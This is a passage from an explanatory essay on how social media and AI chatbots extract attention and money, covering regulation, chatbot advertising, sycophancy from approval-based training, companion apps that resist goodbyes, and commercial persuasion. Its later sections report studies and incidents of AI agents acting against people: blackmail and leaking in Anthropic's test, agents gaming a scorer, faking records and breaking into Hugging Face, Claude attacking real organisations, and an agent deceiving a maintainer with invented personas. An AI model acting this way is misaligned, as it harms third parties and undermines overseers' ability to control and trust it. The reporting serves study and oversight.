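In 2024, the Commission secured a smaller change to TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok launched in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. After the Commission opened an investigation, TikTok withdrew the scheme and made a legally binding promise not to bring it back in the EU.

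The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on a text before it becomes law, so companies have no duties under it yet.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having an account. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the regulator, eSafety, said that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts.

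That figure shows that the companies acted, but one child may have several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones with a false age. It also doesn't show whether anybody slept better or felt happier. eSafety has arranged a longer evaluation of such effects with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The results should be useful because the law applies to whole groups of friends at once, whereas people in the trials quit alone. But the law doesn't make feeds less compelling for adults, or for children who watch YouTube without logging in.

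### Do these cases punish speech?

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, argues that the distinction between design and content is false. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, he says. He concludes that any harm comes from what users post, and that Section 230 protects platforms from liability for those posts. The legal scholar Eric Goldman also considers how a site presents other people's posts to be an editorial decision. Masnick worries about small websites as well as Meta, because every forum has to put its posts in some order and few could afford a trial over it.

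The judge in K.G.M.'s case rejected this argument, ruling that her claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". Masnick's example shows that a feed needs interesting posts to hold anyone's attention, but it doesn't show that design has no effect. Measuring that effect would require changing the design while keeping the posts the same. If a teenager watched the same selection of videos for 40 minutes with autoplay off and 60 minutes with it on, autoplay would account for the extra 20 minutes, whoever made the videos.

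This reply is convincing for autoplay and late-night notifications but weaker for ranking, since choosing what to put first is a large part of an editor's job. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to display as protected expression when those choices follow the platforms' own content standards. The majority left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. X's feed falls somewhere between the two, because it responds to behaviour but the company sets the weights.

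Claims of deception are legally stronger than claims about design. Section 230 offers little protection to a company that misleads people about how it uses their data, because the misleading statements are the company's own, not its users'. Meta nevertheless calls the New Mexico privacy case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". That objection is weaker because the jurors rejected the claim about removing harmful content, so they did not penalize Facebook for what it removed or left up.

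### Can one plaintiff's history show harm to millions?

Meta responded to the K.G.M. verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health has many causes and "cannot be linked to a single app", but K.G.M. did not have to prove that a single app was responsible. Someone with other troubles can still win damages from a company that made those troubles worse, just as a driver who hits a person with a weak heart is responsible for the injury.

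Her verdict is also compatible with the small average effects that researchers have found, since the average can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. But it does not show how many people are, because the jury heard about one young woman and not from the many others who used the same features without harm. Measuring how common such injuries are requires studying users who never sued.

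The states' case against Meta might have made more of that evidence public. The states alleged that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and poor body image, and that the company played down what it knew. According to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying the evening before the settlement and defended its record on child safety. Zuckerberg had not yet testified.

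## Do AI chatbots extract attention and money in the same way?

A feed generally earns more the longer people use it, but a long conversation may increase or reduce a chatbot's earnings, depending on who pays for the chatbot. Chatbot companies make money from subscriptions, usage fees, advertising and purchases inside companion apps, whose chatbots are sold as friends, partners or confidants.

### What a longer conversation is worth

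Subscriptions usually cost the same each month however much the subscriber types. In January 2026 OpenAI charged $8 a month for ChatGPT Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに低価格プラン「Go」、月額8ドルで無料版の10倍の利用枠* (2026). Every reply uses computing power, so in simplified form:

*profit from a subscriber = monthly fee − (messages × cost per message)*

*profit from a free user = messages × (advertising revenue per message − cost per message)*

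Suppose, with invented figures, that each message costs the company 1 cent. The company keeps $15 from a $20 subscriber who sends 500 messages a month, but loses $5 on one who sends 2,500. If advertisements bring in 1.5 cents per message, it makes $2.50 from a free user who sends 500 messages and $12.50 from one who sends 2,500. If advertisements bring in only half a cent, it loses money on both, and more on the heavier user. Feeds seldom have this problem, because showing someone one more post costs very little.

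OpenAI's limits on cheap plans suggest that heavy use is expensive for the company. In January, free users could send only a few messages to GPT-5.2 every five hours, and Go subscribers could send ten times as many. OpenAI also made a faster model the default on both plans, which The Decoder's *OpenAI brings cheaper subscription tier "Go" to more markets* describes as a way to save money.

A flat fee weakens a company's motive to extract attention but doesn't remove it. Someone who rarely opens a chatbot has little reason to renew, so the company gains from extra use until the customer feels the fee is worth paying. It may gain even more from people who forget to cancel, like many subscribers in the card study by Einav and his colleagues. A flat-fee chatbot is therefore more likely to take money from people who hardly use it than to take time from heavy users.

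With usage fees, by contrast, long conversations bring a model's owner more revenue, because businesses that build products on the model commonly pay for the amount of text it processes. But these businesses see the bill and have reason to keep it down, unless their own customers pay for longer use.

Companion apps have the most to gain from frequent visits. They make money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). Of the six apps in the study, three carried advertisements and five sold premium extras.

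### Advertising in and around chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. On 21 October it announced an expansion to 26 more countries, bringing the total to 89, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they would be labeled and kept separate from the answers, and that the company would never sell users' data to advertisers. OpenAI also said that during the test it would show no advertisements to people it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. It added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Free users can turn off the advertisements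 in exchange for fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

The system matches advertisements to the current conversation and, if the user allows it, to past ones. Somebody who asks about meals for marathon training might see an advertisement for grocery deliveries. Advertisers pay each time an advertisement appears or is clicked, and OpenAI suggests a starting bid of no more than $3 to $5 per click, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. People often tell a chatbot directly what they might buy, whereas a feed's operator has to infer it from their behaviour. Longer conversations also leave more room for advertisements, so OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still earn more from people who talk for longer.

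OpenAI so far earns little from advertising per user. In August it said advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or roughly 83 cents for each of its about 1.2 billion weekly users. Meta's latest results work out at nearly $70 a year per daily user. The comparison is rough, because many ChatGPT users see no advertisements and weekly users may visit less often, but it shows how much OpenAI could gain by making its advertising more like Meta's. OpenAI has begun testing agents sponsored by businesses, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes its plan to let businesses reach consumers in "more native ways".

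*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot tell whether OpenAI has tilted a response towards a product, because they lack access to the training data and methods. This is a reason for outside audits, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise to keep answers independent.

Meta can profit from a conversation with its assistant, Meta AI, without putting an advertisement in it. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used these conversations in most regions to choose posts and advertisements on its other services. If someone asks Meta AI about hiking boots, for example, a boot advertisement aimed at them on Instagram can be worth more in the advertising auction.

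Meta says it does not use conversations about certain subjects, such as philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, to target advertisements. Users cannot opt out of having their other conversations with Meta AI used this way, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend the practice.

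### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. It can arise from training even if nobody wants it. Developers have a model produce many answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. If the score includes users' approval, and users approve of flattering answers, the model becomes more flattering.

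The effect depends on how much approval counts. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and developers score each possible answer as follows:

*score = quality + (weight × predicted chance of a thumbs-up)*

Suppose a chatbot's answers are scored by adding their quality to their chance of a thumbs-up, multiplied by a weight. A frank answer has a quality of 0.9 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.6 and a 90% chance. The frank answer scores higher when the weight is 0.5 (1.15 to 1.05), but the flattering one scores higher when the weight is 1 (1.5 to 1.4). Approval is a proxy objective here, much as a reply is on X.

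Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second post, it said that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

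According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers noticed before the launch that the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI went ahead because the update did well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. OpenAI says these tests looked at thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how people used the model. Tests that measure users' approval are bad at catching a model that has learned to seek too much approval.

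OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the company had changed the model's memory and data at the same time, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. De Freitas and his co-authors cite two earlier papers, by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, both from 2023, that also connect flattery with training on people's preferences.

This kind of flattery is misalignment, and it may bring users back more often, but the extra reward in April was for users' approval, not for time spent using the chatbot. Users can also push back. They noticed the change within days and the company reversed it, although they might not have noticed a milder version.

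### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas and his co-authors found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. A chatbot company can tell from a goodbye when a user wants to stop, while a company that runs a feed can only guess.

To see how apps use this information, the researchers tested six popular AI companions. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two researchers read each reply to the goodbye and looked for attempts to make the user stay, such as "You're leaving already?" Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained such an attempt, with rates of 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. There were none from the sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs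 to a public benefit corporation.

The audit cannot show whether the companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and people may like clingy ones. Advertising does not clearly explain the differences, since Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carried none. But Flourish's result shows that a companion can let people leave.

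The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After saying goodbye, people who got a plain farewell sent 0.23 messages on average and left after 16 seconds. Those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. People who got replies that used pleading or guilt sent about one message.

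Curiosity explained why people in the "one more thing" group stayed, and anger led people in every group to send more messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for this behavior, which is that fluent language gives such a strong impression of a mind that people may respond as if to one even when they know they are talking to software.

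This comes close to the definition of attention extraction, because the replies prolonged conversations that people were trying to end. But the evidence is limited because the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have minded staying. The extra time was also under a minute and a half. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that measures only the length of each visit could lose customers.

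### Attachment and harm

A person can become attached to a chatbot without being harmed by it. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, some users reported something like grief. Their reaction shows how much the companion meant to them and how much a company can hurt its customers by changing a product. But people also grieve for friends who were good for them, so grief alone doesn't show that using the chatbot was harmful. To show that, researchers need to find that it makes people lonelier, leads them to see less of others or makes them feel worse.

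The largest trial does not settle whether AI chatbots extract attention and money as other technology does. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

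The researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so loneliness may have led to longer use. They also did not include a group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness during the trial could have had other causes, such as the time of year.

The researchers did assign the voice at random. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, 42% longer than the 4.35 minutes for people with text. Yet at the same length of use, the engaging-voice group was less lonely and less emotionally dependent, although this advantage faded among heavy users. A design that lengthens use therefore does not always make people more dependent.

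The evidence is more concerning for people who choose AI companions and keep using them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who talked to chatbots most at the first survey tended to rely on them more for company at the second. Heavier users at the second survey tended to spend less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower wellbeing.

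These links were weak, and chatbot use at the start had no direct link with later wellbeing. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. Most of the original users did not answer the second survey. About a quarter of those who did had stopped using Character.AI, so evidently many people can leave.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a small trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People assigned to a companion may get less attached than people who seek one out, but the trial is still useful evidence against treating every companion as addictive.

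Other studies have found benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. For someone with nobody to talk to, an hour with a companion chatbot may replace an hour of scrolling or television rather than an hour with a friend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the effects seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it.

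That review also discusses psychosis and suicide among people who used chatbots. It reports no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, but also a lack of systematic studies. A trial of 183 people, or even 981, could easily miss a rare and serious harm, for the same reason that trials of feeds could.

### Selling through conversation

Chatbots can also influence what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, and others asked a chatbot powered by one of five leading models.

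| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed which books the system promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

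The last column shows how accurately people identified promoted books on average, scoring anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Moving from search to a neutral chatbot made no clear difference to people's choices, but telling the chatbot to persuade changed the choices of about 34 more people in every 100. The models praised sponsored books. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics were most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored book. Labels did not reduce sponsored choices by a statistically significant amount.

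OpenAI says it labels advertisements and keeps them outside the answer, a format closer to the neutral chatbot than to the persuasive ones. The 61.2% figure is therefore better evidence of what a company might gain by dropping that separation than of what ChatGPT's advertisements do now. A sponsored agent that argued for its owner's products would be closer to the persuasive chatbots.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. They could swap their book for $1, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their books fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. A reader may be just as happy with a different novel, but a bad recommendation for other purchases can cost more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored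 flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their operator nudged them. The paper also found that users could defend themselves simply by asking for a table of the options.

Chatbots may now be better at this kind of persuasion than people who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. On political questions, debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

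Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. An advertiser could therefore benefit from a chatbot that produces many claims quickly, whether or not they are accurate.

The researchers then tested whether a conversation could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked by text to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can persuade people to give money, but donating part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity barely counts as money extraction. Participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas many people would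 refuse to talk to a salesman.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a typical gap of ten months. This fading matters less to a seller, who needs the effect to last only until the customer pays, than to a political campaign, which needs it to last until election day.

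## What evidence is there that AI systems act against people?

The case for worrying about rogue AI is that a misaligned system could do more harm as it becomes more capable, even if it doesn't hate anyone. The spam filter in the example was misaligned, but it could only hide mail. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a web browser, can do many more things, some of which may harm people who have no connection with the task.

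### From a flawed goal to harmful action

Imagine an agent that compares plans like this:

*value of a plan = chance of success − (weight × damage to others)*

If developers reward only success, the weight an agent gives to damage may end up close to zero. Suppose that this weight is 0.05, that breaking into another company's computers counts as 1 unit of damage, and that the agent can't complete its task honestly. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking in successfully values the attempt at 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so it does better to give up. A more capable agent with the same weight but a 20% chance of success values the attempt at 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 and goes ahead.

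Real models don't apply a formula like this, but training that rewards high scores can have a similar effect. Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way they did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

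Resistance to correction can arise in the same way. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. If an honest report would lead someone to stop it, the goal also gives it a reason to deceive. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, argues that as AI systems get better at pursuing goals, they will by default use any strategy that might work, including criminal ones. That default may not hold, because developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and accept correction. Experiments are needed to show whether that training is strong enough.

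### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study called "Agentic Misalignment". Salib describes how its researchers tested 16 leading models from several companies. They told each model that it was handling email for a firm and usually gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The firm's emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The model could send emails itself.

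Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, nobody threatened to replace the model, but the firm adopted a policy that conflicted with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked the plans in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while several other models leaked them in 99% or 100%.

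In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

The researchers also ran control versions without the threat or the conflict. The models behaved properly in these, apart from one leak in a hundred runs by Llama 4 Maverick. This is good evidence that the threat or conflict caused the harmful behaviour. Rates of harmful behaviour also stayed high when the researchers gave the model no particular goal and told it that its replacement would share its aims, so loyalty to an assigned goal cannot fully explain the behaviour.

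Critics object that the scenarios forced the outcome. Some of the emails showed that Kyle's colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind, which left the model to choose between accepting replacement and harming him. Salib concedes that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. Anthropic itself called the oxygen scenario "extremely contrived". The percentages therefore describe what models do once they are in the trap, and a forecast needs another number as well:

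*chance of blackmail = chance of such a situation × chance of blackmail in that situation*

If one deployment in 100,000 led to a situation like Kyle's, a 96% blackmail rate would produce about 10 cases per million deployments. How often such situations occur is unknown. Salib says such dilemmas arise often because companies replace models all the time, but replacement alone does not create one. The model would also need access to news of its replacement, a damaging secret, and a means of using that secret, and it would have to have no apparent better option.

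Models may also detect that a scenario is fake. When Anthropic prompted them to consider this before acting, they misbehaved less in the runs where they flagged the scenario as a possible test. Salib infers that they might behave worse in real use than in the laboratory. That is possible, but the flagged runs were not a random sample. More careful reasoning in those runs may have made the models both more likely to flag a test and less likely to misbehave.

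### What changed after the blackmail test

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Anthropic now thinks the earlier blackmail behaviour came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If so, stories about evil AI helped produce the behaviour that people then cited as evidence that AI is evil. A model that imitates a fictional character can still send a real threat, but this explanation suggests that different training could fix the problem.

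Anthropic tried two kinds of training. The first used artificial dilemmas much like the test and brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. Because the training so closely resembled the test, this result is weak evidence of how the model would behave in other situations. The second used conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that this achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much training text. This is stronger evidence of a general change, because giving advice is quite different from being threatened with replacement, as the model is in the test.

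*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a rerun of the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several companies. The models clearly refused to leak secrets. Some blackmail runs hit a length limit before finishing, but their reasoning was also heading towards refusal. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. A good reason to want them is that Claude Opus 4.7, though newer than Haiku 4.5, kept attacking a real company in 2026 after recognising that the company was real.

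### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a practice program to obtain a hidden code. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to have no internet access or contact with other agents.

OpenAI asked two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the intrusion to an agent that decided its task was impossible. On 8 July it found a way to leave messages on a service that all the sandboxes shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and by 13 July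 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right code for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents began looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some hoped to find clues on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. On 10 July an agent found working login details for the site exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents broke into its servers. About 700 took part. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's internal messaging.

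The agents did all this to satisfy a check that did not exist. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its code, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

Wijk and his colleagues judge that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, and about 60 as having this as their main motive. It labelled around 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions more, but both accounts describe an attempt to cheat on a test.

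Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before it made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

#### Did the agents know they were doing something wrong?

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in.

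A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and would not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found at most six that considered it.

Deception was common, but attempts to mislead people were rare. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer. One of the worst attempts to mislead people was a misleading description attached to malicious code. People also use the records of an agent's work to find out what it has done, so a technique for fooling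 the scorer could hide misconduct from them.

The agents showed little sign of wanting to survive. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help others to cheat. Most of these had little computing budget left, but one with plenty also agreed after others pressed it to. In the blackmail test, by contrast, the models acted to avoid replacement. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from earlier training that taught agents to work together on shared tasks.

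#### What OpenAI missed

Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, during training. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of the messages. They rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the messages, and let the tests resume. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July, and by the end of that day agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that failed to act on several warnings.

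OpenAI also found that complicated cheating had become more frequent while it trained a model that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Such rewards may have encouraged more cheating, much as thumbs-up ratings seem to have encouraged GPT-4o's flattery.

The outside investigation also has limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the review covered only 7 to 13 July for most purposes. The investigators spent six days at the company. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though that model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable. The counts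 of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives because they come from stored records.

### Running the test again with safeguards

OpenAI had not given the agents the protections that ChatGPT normally has. It later built an evaluation of how readily a model would compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100. This simulation is more informative than the story about Kyle because it recreates conditions that had already led to a real attack.

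A hundredfold reduction is large, but how much misbehavior remains depends on the original rate and on how often people use the system. If 5% of agents misbehaved without the safeguards, about 0.05% would do so with them, or 500 cases in a million equally difficult tasks. Most people don't ask ChatGPT to do anything resembling ExploitGym, so the number in normal use should be far lower.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what to look for. Such monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down their plans, as the agents in July did openly.

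### Three organisations that Claude attacked

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

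Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Claude could not reach its intended target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Claude had written early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

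In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after it determined that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three. But the models faced different situations, and a single run cannot establish a trend.

*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) has a headline that doesn't fit Anthropic's account. Claude used a connection that somebody had left open, and Anthropic says Claude never deliberately tried to escape. The company calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the package incident, since Claude had a false belief about where it was. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after its belief had changed.

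### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread over 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). Most of the actions belonged to one long episode, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere.

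In that episode, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

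Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but deception helped with the task, which is what the argument from flawed goals predicts. This case is more troubling than the faked records at OpenAI because the agent aimed its lies at people. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that those people were real.

### Were the tests to blame?

Sceptics can point out that these incidents happened under unusual conditions, since the testers had removed safeguards and given the agents hacking tasks. An agent told to attack computers is more likely to attack the wrong ones than an agent told to book a hotel. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, so the incidents are weak evidence about everyday use.

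Errors in the tests also help explain how agents reached real systems and why some of them kept trying. Many ExploitGym tasks had no intended solution that worked. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that an agent could not succeed within the rules, and Anthropic's prompts contained false information about internet access.

But they don't explain everything. Some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task. The OpenAI agents did not think Hugging Face was a practice target, and most joined the attack anyway. Companies also give workers impossible deadlines and badly configured computers, and still expect them not to break into other firms. If an agent behaves safely only when every instruction is correct and every connection is closed, its safety depends on people never making a mistake.

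### Malice, control and extinction

These events show that AI systems have taken unauthorised action in the real world. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the definition of rogue AI because the agents went outside their authorised limits and damaged another company's interests. The Anthropic cases fit the definition less well because the prompts didn't limit where Claude could look.

None of the investigators found malice, so the film villain is a poor description of what happened. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

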